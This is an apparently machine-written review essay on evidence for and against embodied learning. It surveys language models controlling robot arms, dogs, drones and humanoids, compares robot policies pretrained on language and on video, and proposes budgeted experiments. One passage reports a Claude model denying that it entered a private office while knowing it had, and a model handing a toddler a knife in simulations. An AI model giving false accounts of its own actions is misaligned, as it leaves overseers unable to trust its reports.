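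The route-planning failures look more like poor spatial understanding. The models kept choosing points on a straight line to the destination, even when a wall was in the way. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on this task, but Sharrock and colleagues think it was lucky, because its failed attempts happened to move the robot round the corner.

During testing, models also drove the robot down stairs. They began to avoid stairs once the researchers told them that the robot had wheels, so the mistake came from missing information about the robot's body rather than about the danger of stairs to wheeled robots. But the models often failed to recognise stairs in the camera image, and sometimes drove off the edge while moving closer to take a picture.

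Google DeepMind had given one of the models, Gemini ER 1.5, extra training in reasoning about the physical world. It succeeded in only 8 of 30 runs (27%), compared with 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini ER 1.5 may also be based on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, since the two respond at about the same speed. If so, the extra training may have helped the smaller model without bringing it up to the level of the larger one.

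### Writing programs for robot dogs and drones

A language model can also control a robot by writing a program for it. In August 2025, Anthropic divided eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and gave each a day to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that this team took about half as long on the tasks both teams completed. Neither team managed to program its dog to bring back the ball.

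At the time of the first phase, Claude Opus 4.1 could not even connect to the robot by itself. In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. A researcher plugged in a laptop, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands. The model finished four tasks in 9 minutes 35 seconds. The same four had taken the human team with Claude 181 minutes and the team without it 361 minutes.

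Much of this was software work, such as connecting to the dog's camera and getting data from its laser scanner. Example code and instructions for this are online, so a model trained on text should be good at it.

Fetching the ball was a better test of physical control. After some practice, people steering the dog by hand could gently push the ball home. In three trials, Opus 4.7 got the dog behind the ball but could not control where the ball went. The human teams' programs had also failed at this stage, although a researcher with more robotics experience later wrote one that worked. Opus 4.7 was much faster than the non-experts at programming the robot, but no more successful at the final task.

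Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* describes a similar test in which a drone had to find and follow a person in an office. Engineers working with AI coding tools first set a standard for each of five parts of the job. Claude Fable 5, the best of the 15 models tested, met the standard on four parts in at least one of ten simulated runs, but its average result met it on only three. It did worst at turning video of the office into a 3D model. In a real flight, errors in its 3D model led it to mistake a wall for a doorway and fly the drone into the wall.

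### Choosing the robot's movements

In July 2026, language models still mostly failed when they had to choose a robot arm's movements themselves. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested them with a simulated arm on kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. After every small movement, the model received new pictures, along with readings from force sensors in the gripper. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 5.5% of its attempts, and many models never succeeded.

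OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee then had the model paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a robot arm. By the fifth attempt, the painting was remarkably good. The arm was an SO-101, which costs about $150, according to Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026).

Huxiu also reports results from an evaluation by RoboCurve. Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 trials, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

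One likely reason is that a slot, unlike a bowl, leaves no room for an error of a few centimetres. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) had Astra estimate the distance to objects in simulated scenes. In three examples, its average error was between 1.9 and 3.8 centimetres. On four difficult tasks, giving it an exact map of distances raised its success rate from 47.5% to 67.5%. The size of this gain is uncertain because each condition had only 40 trials, but Astra clearly had other problems too, since it still failed about a third of the time with the map.

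Zhou and colleagues also gave Astra a sense of touch, on five simulated tasks such as putting a bottle on a shelf.

| What Astra received | Success |
|---|---|
| Camera images | 14% |
| Camera images and images from touch sensors | 30% |
| Camera images and a written description of the forces | 50% |
| All three | 48% |

Astra used touch better when it received the forces as words and numbers. We would expect this of a model that learned from language first. Some failures blamed on a lack of bodily experience may therefore come from giving the model sensory data in a form it can't use well.

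On real robots, Astra completed 40% of trials without having seen a demonstration. It reliably picked up simple objects and put them down, but it failed every trial of some tasks that restricted how the arm could move. Astra did better in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), where a two-armed robot had to select the right object. It succeeded in 90% of trials, compared with 30% for conventional control software. Each of Astra's attempts cost about $5, so a thousand would cost about $5,000.

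### Astra against specialised robot policies

Specialised robot policies usually learn from recordings of robot movements. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared Astra with 40 such policies on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a robot with two arms. Astra received pictures from three cameras and chose where each gripper should go and at what angle. Ordinary software then worked out how to move the joints. Astra attempted each task 50 times, making 2,100 trials in total.

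It succeeded 22.5% of the time on average, ahead of all 40 specialised policies. The table compares it with DM0.5, the best of them.

| Kind of task | Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Following open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Coping with varied scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Remembering earlier events | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Completing many steps | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precise movement | 4.0% | 16.8% |
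| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra's lead depends on the mix of tasks. It did best on tasks where it had to work out what to do. It succeeded in 40% of trials on a task that required solving an equation, while no specialised policy succeeded in any. But it built a tower of blocks in only 2% of trials, compared with 79% for the best specialised policy. In one trial, it knocked the tower over while reaching for the next block.

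The comparison also favoured Astra because it received a written description of each task and how the benchmark scored it, which the specialised policies did not. Two other language models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash, had the same text and the same controls but succeeded in only 0.9% and 1.9% of trials, so the text and the software that moved the joints were not enough to produce Astra's result.

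Zhang and colleagues began testing Astra on real robots but stopped after it repeatedly gave unsafe commands and damaged equipment. Nobody was hurt.

Demonstrations had mixed effects. Zhang and colleagues found that showing Astra one example of a task lowered its success rate from 22.9% to 17.9% with images and to 12.9% with text. In five tasks used by Zhou and colleagues, a combination of video frames, written steps and recorded movements raised Astra's success rate from 64% to 86%, but video frames alone made no difference. *VICTR* (2026) gave Astra ten demonstrations, which helped it less than they helped π0.5, a widely used specialised policy. The paper concluded that Astra plans well and that its main limitation is carrying out the plan.

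Newer models have improved quickly. By late November 2026, general-purpose language models held the top two places in an index that combines several benchmarks, compiled by Playground, a company that evaluates robot policies (*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating*, 2026). On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best policy could complete at least 80% of the time had risen from 25% to 43% in three months. Performance on precision tasks, which had not measurably improved in the previous year, also rose sharply. But robots were still slow, and most tasks on real robots remained unsolved.

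### A simulated humanoid doing housework

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, previewed a benchmark with physical robot arms in October 2026 and one with a simulated humanoid in November. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes the second. Its robot is a Unitree G1 with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, the model followed the same procedure:

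1. It practised the task five times, in a different scene each time.
2. It kept only the notes and programs it had written.
3. It attempted the task in ten new scenes, starting each time from a copy of those files.

GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts and scored 71.0 out of 100 with partial successes included. Claude Fable 5.2 came second with a score of 57.5. All the models could walk the robot to a goal without disturbing the packages in its way, and Astra succeeded every time at playing a tune on a toy piano and doing a sum on an abacus.

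Housework was much harder. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and none managed to leave any laundry in the washing machine. The piano and the abacus have rigid parts in fixed places, so a model can work out where each part is. Clothes change shape whenever the robot touches them, and it is much harder to describe or calculate how a shirt will fold.

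The practice rounds make it harder to draw conclusions about whether general intelligence needs a body. The model's actions changed what it saw, and it used what it learned from earlier attempts in later ones, so this was embodied learning, although the model's parameters stayed the same. But the model had already learned mainly from text and images, and it practised each task only five times. If so little practice is enough, that favours the view that general intelligence can be learned from language first.

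### The same situation in text and with a robot

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely and honestly in the written scenarios, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

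Haiku presumably knows that toddlers should not have knives, since the models were nearly always safe in the written versions. But a written scenario states the important facts outright, whereas a robot has to notice them in a camera image while it is moving. Researchers could separate the two problems by giving the model an accurate written description of the scene as the robot moves. If the model then stopped handing over the knife, it had failed to perceive the danger, and if it continued, it could not apply what it knew while acting.

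Misperception does not explain all of the failures. Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, even though it knew or suspected that it had. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to expose failures, so these rates do not show how often a robot would misbehave in a home.

Both camps can explain the results. Supporters of embodied learning would say that a model that has only read about danger does not fully understand it, while supporters of language-first learning would say that the model needs better vision. But the results count against an optimistic form of the language-first view, that adding images after text is enough to make good judgement carry over to a robot.

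### What the models had already seen

None of these models is text-only, so their successes cannot support the claim that language is enough. Their training may also have included robot data. OpenAI does not publish a full list of Astra's training data. It once closed its robotics team because robot data was so expensive, but it has returned to the field and plans to build humanoids, according to Huxiu. That gave it a reason to include recordings of robots. Anthropic is more open about this. Ilie and colleagues say that the progress in Project Fetch did not come from a concerted effort to improve Claude at robotics.

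The size of Astra's lead over GPT-5.5 is hard to explain without knowing what changed in training. Williams reports that OpenAI promoted Astra's ability to operate a computer and make 3D models, including one of a car transmission. If Astra learned these skills by trial and error in design software, it may have practised judging and changing the positions of objects on a screen. That would be embodied learning only in the broadest sense, but it could help Astra guide a robot arm to a block.

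Models may also have seen the tests before. Berman and colleagues worried that standard exercises such as balancing a pole appear often in training data, so they invented a game in which the model keeps a ball in the air with two flippers. Newer Claude models generally did better than older ones on the standard exercises, but all the models did badly at the new game when they had to control the flippers directly. Either the new game was harder, or familiarity had helped the models with the standard exercises.

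Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that Astra does not just repeat memorised movements. They tested it on eight objects that it could already pick up. It still picked up all eight when they turned the camera images upside down, and six when they swapped left and right. When they reversed the directions in which commands moved the arm, it succeeded four times. In one of these trials, it wrote that it had got forwards and backwards the wrong way round.

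Each condition had only eight trials, and the reversed commands came with a changed list of permitted positions, which hinted at the reversal. Even so, a memorised movement would have sent the arm the wrong way. The ability to notice and correct such a mistake could have come from text, images or robot recordings.

### How much the other software does

Something else nearly always controls part of the robot. The table shows how the work was divided in several tests.

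| Test | What the language model chose | What other software did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butter-Bench | Where to go and what to write | Steered, mapped the building and avoided obstacles | 40% for the best model |
| Astra on RoboDojo | Where to put the grippers | Calculated the joint movements | 22.5% |
| Berman's robot arm | Small movements of the gripper | Turned them into joint movements | 0% to 5.5% |
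| Berman's humanoid | Motor commands, directly or through a program | Ran the program, if there was one | Never stood up |

The software that moves an arm's joints mostly uses inverse kinematics, a geometric calculation of the joint angles that will put a hand in a given place, which requires no training. This matters to the dispute because it means Astra's results on RoboDojo do not depend on a second system that learned by acting through a body.

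Many walking robots use a neural network that learned to balance, often through trial and error in a simulator. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), Astra beat the comparison methods on 13 of 30 humanoid tasks, but networks that had already learned to control the whole body handled much of the control. When Astra had to control a robot hand's fingers directly, it had trouble coordinating them. A system that combines a language model with a trained walking controller has learned partly by acting, even if the language model has not.

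Human engineers also provide a lot of help. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* describes a system that writes programs to control robots. With suitable tools, the system did about as well as π0.5 when objects changed places, and better when instructions were reworded. Berman and colleagues found that a language model supervising a trained, specialised policy generally did worse than the policy alone, except on some tasks the policy could not do.

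Software can take over perception as well. In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026), a Claude agent received information directly from the simulator instead of judging everything from pictures. It completed 84.9% of tasks on LIBERO, the benchmark from which Berman and colleagues adapted their kitchen tasks. The two studies also used different control methods, so their scores are not directly comparable. But such a large difference suggests the models could plan the tasks and had more trouble seeing exactly where things were.

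### Slow computers or poor understanding

A legged robot has to correct its balance constantly. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling one in real time takes about 83 decisions a second. The language models made one decision every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so they would need to be 200 to 400 times faster. Huxiu reports that when Astra tried to control a robot dog's legs 50 times a second, it kept going for only five seconds. Astra may have failed only because it was too slow, in which case the test doesn't show whether it understands walking.

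Researchers can remove this problem by pausing the simulator while the model computes its next action. Berman and colleagues did this, but the models still could not make the humanoid stand up. Similarly, Astra used up its allowance of simulator time on RoboDojo only when it moved, but it succeeded in just 4% of precision trials. Slow computing therefore cannot fully explain the failures. Other possible causes are poor vision, too little knowledge of how objects behave when they touch, and too little control over a movement once it begins.

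People steering the robot dog in Project Fetch could watch the ball continuously and correct the dog at once. A cheap control would slow them down by showing them one still picture every few seconds and making them type each command. If they then failed as often as the model, the interface would explain the model's failures. If they still brought the ball back, they would have to be using knowledge or spatial judgement that the model lacked.

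### Which versions of the necessity claim are weaker

On RoboDojo, Astra controlled a robot's hand with only ordinary software between the model and the joints. The robot results count most strongly against the claim that a language model needs a specialised policy, trained on robot data, to turn its plans into hand movements. Even if OpenAI included some robot data in Astra's training, a general-purpose model can evidently replace a specialised one for some tasks.

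These results count less against the claim that a system needs some embodied learning before it can act competently, because the training may have included robot data. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a result as good as Astra's was 30% if the claim is false. If the claim is true, suppose the chance was 2% without robot data in training and 30% with it. If we knew that Astra had never seen robot data or practised in anything like a physical world, the result would count against the claim by 15 to 1. If we think there is an even chance that it had, the probability of the result under the claim rises to 16%, and the ratio falls to less than 2 to 1. A full account of Astra's training would therefore be more useful than many further trials with robot arms.

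The claim that precise or fast movement requires practice has held up better. Astra failed at fitting puzzle pieces, building towers and coordinating fingers, while policies trained on robot data did much better at building towers. But performance on precision tasks improved rapidly in autumn 2026, so these failures may not be permanent. The failures also don't show that practice must come before language.

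These tasks provide little evidence for or against the broadest claim, that general intelligence itself needs a body. Most of them measure how well a model can see, plan simple actions and move objects. A person with paralysed hands would also fail to load a dishwasher, but that wouldn't show that they lacked general intelligence.

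## Robots that learn from nothing, from language or from video

GPT-6 Astra's success with robot arms is hard to interpret because OpenAI has not fully disclosed what it trained the model on. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by training smaller robot policies themselves. They keep the robot, the recorded demonstrations and the tasks the same, and change only the network's pretraining.

A network stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights. Before robot training, the weights may be random, so the network starts with no knowledge. They may also come from a model trained on images and text, or from one trained to generate video. Researchers train each version on robot demonstrations, then test it on objects, instructions and places that the demonstrations did not include.

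Nearly all these robots learn by copying people. A person steers the robot through a task many times, and the network learns to predict the person's next movement from the camera image. During training, the network's predictions never affect the next image it receives, so this is not embodied learning as defined here. The experiments show which earlier knowledge makes copying easier and how far the copied skill generalizes.

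### How a language model or a video model becomes a robot policy

A vision-language model (VLM) combines a vision encoder with a language model. Developers turn it into a vision-language-action model (VLA) in three steps:

1. They start with the weights of a VLM that has learned from images and text on the web.
2. They give it the camera image and the written instruction from one moment in a demonstration.
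3. They train it to output the person's next movement, such as how far the gripper moved and whether it closed.

Google's RT-2 began this approach in 2023. It could handle objects and symbols that were missing from its robot data, which *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) calls the canonical evidence that knowledge from the web carries over to robot control. RT-2 output movements as text tokens, the same way it output words. According to *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), other VLAs such as π0 instead have an "action expert", a second network that turns the VLM's internal numbers into continuous movements.

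A world-action model starts from a video generator, which has learned to continue a clip plausibly. Developers train it on robot recordings to produce both the coming frames and the movements that go with them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?*, express the difference as probabilities:

- **VLA:** P(movement | present)
- **World-action model:** P(future | present) × P(movement | present and future)

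The video generator has already learned a good deal about the first factor from internet video, so it needs robot data mainly to learn the second, the movement that leads from one scene to the next. Zhang and colleagues consider this an easier problem. Some world-action models predict the future before the movements, while others generate the frames and movements together.

The robot does not need a finished video. Most video generators start with random noise and remove it in steps until a picture appears. *DiT4DiT* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) takes numbers from inside the network partway through this process and passes them to the part of the system that chooses movements. *TAPESTRY* (2026) argues that the useful knowledge is in the video model's weights, not in the pixels it generates.

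### Random weights against language and images

In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the clearest comparison with random weights. They converted nine VLMs into robot policies in the same way, adding less than 1% new parameters, and trained every policy on the same robot data with the same settings. The table compares one of these policies, built on a roughly 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, with a policy that started from random weights.

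| Test | Random weights | VLM weights |
|---|---|---|
| Calvin: tasks completed in a row, out of five, in an unfamiliar scene | 1.38 | 3.86 |
| SimplerEnv: success on four tasks with a simulated arm | 15.75% | 48% |

*StarVLA-α* (2026) reports the same pattern. Its models shared one training recipe and differed only in their starting weights, and the one that started from random weights did substantially worse on every benchmark.

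In real-robot tests reported in *Igniting VLMs toward the Embodied Space* (2025), a policy without pretraining collected waste successfully in 80% of trials after 1,000 demonstrations, and two pretrained vision-language-action models did so in 100%. In a new environment, the first policy fell to 0%, while the other two stayed above 80%. But the policy without pretraining also had a different design, and at least one of the others, π0, had learned from more than 10,000 hours of robot recordings, so experience with robots may explain much of the gap.

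Starting from random weights also removes the ability to see, knowledge of words and the links between the two all at once. *ContextVLA* (2025) includes an intermediate case in which only the vision encoder is pretrained. These policies got worse when they received eight camera frames instead of one. Starting from a full pretrained VLM reduced or removed the problem, so something beyond basic vision helped. This doesn't show that training on text alone would help, because the language part of a VLM has usually learned from images too.

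Other results in *VLM4VLA* suggest that the visual part of the model limits these policies most. When the researchers kept the vision encoder fixed during robot training, success on SimplerEnv fell from 48% to 24%. Keeping the word embeddings (the numbers that stand for words) fixed made almost no difference.

One explanation is that a model needs different features to guide a hand than to answer questions about a picture. To test this, the researchers trained a VLM to predict movements from real robot images, then kept its vision encoder fixed while they turned the model into a policy. Success rose from 27.6% to 45.7% if the encoder had been trained in the first stage, but only to 28.0% if it had been fixed then too. Training on the web therefore gave the robots a useful start, but not all the visual knowledge they needed.

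A better VLM does not always make a better robot. Kosmos-2, the smallest of the nine, succeeded in 60.4% of trials on SimplerEnv, compared with 44.8% for the largest, which has about 18 times as many parameters. On Calvin, the largest did better than Kosmos-2. Each SimplerEnv score comes from only 96 trials, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

Extra training on questions about distances, positions and robot actions improved the VLMs' answers but not their control of the robot. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* describes a more encouraging result from GroundingPI, a study that changed only the VLM and kept the action expert, robot data and training budget fixed. A VLM specialised in locating named things in images did best in every unfamiliar setting.

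### Language against video

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists following instructions and reasoning as strengths of robots that start from language, and physical dynamics as a strength of those that start from video. This is plausible, since a video of a falling cup shows how it falls, which a caption may leave out.

Video training helps a network predict what a robot's camera will see. *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tested two 14-billion-parameter networks on robot video they had not seen. The network that had first learned from other video had an error of 0.13, compared with 0.40 for the one that started with random weights. Some of the runs ended early, and the test measured prediction rather than success at tasks.

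Ma and colleagues compared language and video more directly, on 24 tabletop tasks with a simulated humanoid. They started with a vision-language model (VLM) and a video model, each with about 2 billion parameters, and trained both on recordings of the tasks. The VLM was trained either to locate objects or to predict features of future frames, and the video model to generate the future frames themselves. They then froze both models and trained an action expert on top of each. The action expert on the video model was up to ten times as data-efficient as the one on the VLM and learned up to seven times as fast.

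This may overstate the advantage of video. *VLM4VLA* found that a VLM does much worse when its vision encoder is frozen while it learns to control a robot, and Ma and colleagues froze their VLM's encoder at that stage. Their video model also relied on language, because it received its instructions through Cosmos-Reason1, a separate model that had learned from text.

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested trained policies by changing one aspect of the scene at a time. The table shows success rates on their benchmark for two-armed robots for π0.5, which started from a VLM, and LingBot-VA, which started from a video model.

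| What changed | π0.5 (language start) | LingBot-VA (video start) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.4% | 92.1% |
| Wording of the instruction | 74.4% | 87.3% |
| Lighting | 49.6% | 89.0% |
| Irrelevant objects added | 56.8% | 87.9% |
| Position of the camera | 45.6% | 28.9% |
| Starting position of the robot | 27.6% | 36.2% |
| Overall, across seven kinds of change | 58.6% | 74.2% |

Lighting and clutter hardly affected LingBot-VA, but it lost 63 points when the camera moved, about twice as many as π0.5. Both lost only four or five points when the wording changed, so starting from language gave no clear advantage there. On a second benchmark, with one arm, π0.5 scored 85.7% and the best video-based policy, Cosmos-Policy, scored 82.2%.

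The policies had learned from very different amounts of robot data. LingBot-VA had trained on about 16,000 hours of recordings from various robots. Cosmos-Policy's only robot data was demonstrations of the test tasks, while π0.5 had also learned from many other robot recordings and from web data. Cosmos-Policy came close to π0.5 with much less robot training, so the second result is better evidence for video than it first appears.

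Other evidence is mixed. *OpenWAM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that world-action models fitted their training conditions better than VLAs, but VLAs generalised better outside them. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) reports that world-action models often made more progress towards the right object and disturbed other objects less, but does not establish that predicting the future was the cause.

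Wang and colleagues tested that question more directly by controlling which parts of a world-action model could exchange information. The robot succeeded in 92.4% of trials when the part that generates movements could use information from the part that predicts video, and in 87.4% when neither part could use information from the other. This supports LeCun's view that predicting what will happen helps a system to act.

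They also compared ways of representing the video. Some encoders are designed to preserve every pixel, while others, including one from the V-JEPA family that LeCun helped develop, keep more abstract features. Both kinds worked well once the researchers had compressed the abstract features, but the best encoder, by a slim margin, was one that reconstructs pixels.

Video-based policies take longer to choose movements because they generate predictions of the future. In Zhang and colleagues' speed test, the video-based policies needed between 0.3 and 5.2 seconds to choose each batch of movements, compared with 0.063 seconds for π0.5. LingBot-VA was the slowest, taking 5.2 seconds with the settings used for the two-armed benchmark.

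Zhang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *W2A*, showed that a robot can benefit from a video model's knowledge without generating video while it works. They trained a new action model from random weights to copy demonstrations while matching some of the video model's internal numbers, then removed the video model. The resulting policy ran about 21 times as fast as a typical world-action model. It scored 95.9% on the LIBERO benchmark, compared with 72.4% for Diffusion Policy, an older method that also starts from random weights.

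### When robot training weakens language

Robot training can damage a VLM's existing knowledge. In *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trace much of this problem to imbalanced data. A demonstration with 300 frames contains 300 images and 300 movements, but only one instruction. If the red cup is always on the left in the demonstrations, the network can learn to reach left and ignore the word "red".

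In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a normally trained VLA relied on such shortcuts. They told it to move the gripper in a certain direction, then changed the picture while keeping the instruction the same. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Picture | Moved in the instructed direction |
|---|---|
| The one that belonged with the instruction | 98% |
| None | 63% |
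| An unrelated one from the same scene | 66% |
| One from a movement in the opposite direction | 35% |

The policy seemed to understand the instruction almost perfectly with the normal picture, but it usually went the wrong way with the opposite one. It had failed to learn to use the word "up" when choosing a movement. The model might still have answered a written question correctly, so this does not prove that it had forgotten what the word means.

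The same weakness appears on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that moves the objects or changes which one the instruction names. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two well-known VLAs, OpenVLA and π0, scored 0% on it.

One remedy is to keep mixing ordinary questions about images into the robot training, although this requires more training and developers have to find the right proportion. Another is to change less of the VLM. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, found that training a small set of added parameters gave a more reliable starting point than changing all the original ones. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) cites evidence that learning actions can also make video models generalise less well.

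*APT* tests a different remedy, training the action expert first. An action expert normally starts with random weights, so its early errors cause harmful updates to the VLM. Xu and colleagues first kept the VLM fixed and taught the action expert to predict movements from images without instructions. They then added instructions and trained everything together. The table shows success at picking up and placing simulated objects.

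| Training method | Familiar objects | New objects | New containers | New objects in a new environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything together from the start | 88% | 56% | 66% | 34% |
| VLM shielded from corrections | 90% | 58% | 40% | 40% |
| Action expert first, VLM shielded | 96% | 74% | 90% | 62% |
| Action expert first, then everything together | 98% | 84% | 92% | 58% |

Shielding the VLM alone helped little, and it worsened the results with new containers. Training the action expert first improved the results in every column. The damage to language can therefore be avoided, at least on these tasks.

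The result is also slightly relevant to Pezzulo and colleagues' argument that experience should come before language. The action expert did better when it learned to move before it received instructions. But the VLM had already learned language, so the experiment tested only the order of steps within robot training and not whether a learner should act before it learns any language.

*LA4VLA* instead pretrains robot policies without images. Lin, Du and colleagues cut existing demonstrations into 33,000 short movements and described each in words, such as lowering an object towards a target. The model learned to predict each movement from its description and the positions of the robot's joints alone. Policies pretrained this way did better than policies pretrained on ordinary demonstrations, and policies pretrained on a mixture of the two did best. Compared with no robot pretraining, the mixture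 raised success from about 70% to 88% on one simulated benchmark and from 38% to 83% on real robots.

A robot can therefore learn something useful about movement from words without seeing anything. The result shows that descriptions help a network organise what it learns from a body, but because the movements themselves came from robot recordings, it does not show that a network can learn to move by reading.

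### What the head start is worth

These comparisons support the claim that learning from language first is more efficient. Given the same demonstrations, a robot that starts from a VLM learns more and copes better with unfamiliar scenes than one that starts from random weights. This is a real saving for a laboratory that can download a VLM for free. But the comparisons match only the robot training and don't count the resources used to train the VLM. If both robots had the same total budget, the one without a VLM might get far more robot data.

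These results provide no evidence that language alone is sufficient, since every policy had learned from images and still needed robot demonstrations. The success of policies that start from video-trained networks also makes it harder to credit language alone for the head start. If a network trained mainly on video gets a similar or larger head start, broad knowledge of the world may be what matters, whatever its source.

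### A robot that starts from nothing

Keen Technologies, a company founded by the game programmer John Carmack, takes nearly the opposite approach. One of its researchers is Richard Sutton, who co-wrote a standard textbook on reinforcement learning. In *Research Directions*, the slides for a 2025 talk, Carmack set out the company's reasons for avoiding language models. He writes on one slide that such models "can know everything without learning anything".

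Carmack wants a system to learn from a single stream of experience, in the order events happen. Developers usually shuffle a language model's training data, and often train game-playing programs in many copies of a game at once, which Carmack calls a crutch in his slides. He also objects that most simulated worlds wait for the learner to move, while the real world keeps going. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) summarises his objection as saying that AI research is too comfortable in "turn-based" simulations.

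Carmack is also sceptical that training on other tasks gives a network a head start on a new one. The slides mention Gato, a network trained on many different tasks, which learned a new game less well than a network starting from scratch. He still considers this a problem to solve, because someone who has played video games for years should not start a new one like a beginner.

The company's test of these ideas is a robot that plays Atari games with a real joystick. Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Atari*, describe how it works:

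1. A small computer runs the game on a 5-inch screen. Markers beside the picture show when the player gains or loses points.
2. A camera films the screen.
3. A desktop computer runs a small neural network, which started with random weights, and uses it to choose one of 18 joystick actions.
4. Three motors move an unmodified Atari joystick, while the game continues.
5. The network adjusts its weights as it plays, using recent and older experience.

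The reported cost is under $1,000, although a desktop computer as powerful as the one used would probably raise the total. The joystick responds about 165 milliseconds after a change on the screen, not counting the time the network needs to choose an action. This is close to a person's reaction time. Such delays matter. According to the slides, some of the best programs for simulated Atari did badly when the company added a delay.

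The network learned six games: Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo. Each run lasted five and a half hours, and the researchers ran each game four or five times with the same settings. The runs took about 145 hours in total, and nobody had to intervene. Earlier versions wore out their gears and joysticks, so the team fitted metal gears, smoothed the movements and added a "reflex" that briefly relaxes a motor when it draws too much current.

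Unlike the robots that copy human demonstrations, this one learns to play entirely through its own physical experience. The experiment shows that cheap hardware can support such learning for days, and that a network can make progress within a few hours without prior knowledge. It doesn't show that the learning is general, because the network learned each game separately and the researchers did not test whether one game helped with the next. The network's skill was also limited, and it lost more points than it won when averaged over the whole of a Pong run, including its clumsy early play.

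After six hours of learning, Javed and colleagues tested each policy on its own robot and on a second robot and joystick built to the same design. All six policies did worse on the second robot, particularly in games that need precise timing. In Pong, the paddle moved towards the ball but kept narrowly missing it. When the network continued learning on the second robot in Pong and Kangaroo, its performance improved.

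If two copies of the same machine differ enough that a policy trained on one works poorly on the other, general knowledge from text or video is unlikely to supply the last bit of precision. This fits Astra's trouble with puzzle pieces and towers of blocks. The result is good evidence that precise movement benefits from practice with the particular body, though that practice could come after language. It does not show how much practice a robot would need if it already knew what a paddle and a ball were.

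Javed and colleagues did not compare their network with one that had such knowledge. They suggest testing it against policies trained in simulation or on a few hours of human play. The section "Four affordable experiments, their costs and what each result would mean" describes an experiment that compares learners on the same rig, including a language-first learner.

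## Four affordable experiments, their costs and what each result would mean

The four experiments below are new proposals, each building on published studies. Together they would cost about $30,000 for computing, equipment and volunteers. This excludes researchers' pay, which would probably cost more than everything else.

About half of the money would go on renting graphics processors (GPUs). An hour on an H100, a chip that many AI laboratories use, cost $2.95 on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a similar price of $2.82. Advertised prices are higher, with a median of $3.53 in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Amazon charged $6.88 for on-demand use in October, according to IntuitionLabs. The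 estimates below use $2.95, so a laboratory that paid Amazon's price would spend more than twice as much on GPUs.

### Equal budgets, different experience

This experiment trains four kinds of small model on the same number of tokens and changes only where the tokens come from.

| Learner | Text tokens | Video tokens | Who chooses the actions in the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 20 billion | None | – |
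| Text and passive video | 10 billion | 10 billion | Another learner |
| Text and action | 10 billion | 10 billion | The learner itself |
| Experience only | None | 20 billion | The learner itself |

All the video comes from one simulated world. The passive learner watches recordings of what an acting learner saw, so both see the same images.

Each model has a billion parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, one run needs:

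6 × 10⁹ parameters × (2 × 10¹⁰) tokens = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations

At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a realistic speed for an H100, that takes about 83 hours. Five runs of each learner, with different random seeds, make 20 runs, which take about 1,700 GPU-hours and cost about $5,000.

Video uses up tokens quickly. Han and colleagues turned each image into 576 tokens. At one frame a second, an hour of video would take about 2.1 million tokens, so 10 billion tokens would cover about 4,800 hours. At 30 frames a second, they would cover only 160 hours. The experimenters would have to choose between more hours of video and a higher frame rate. A learner that sees one frame a second will miss most of a bounce.

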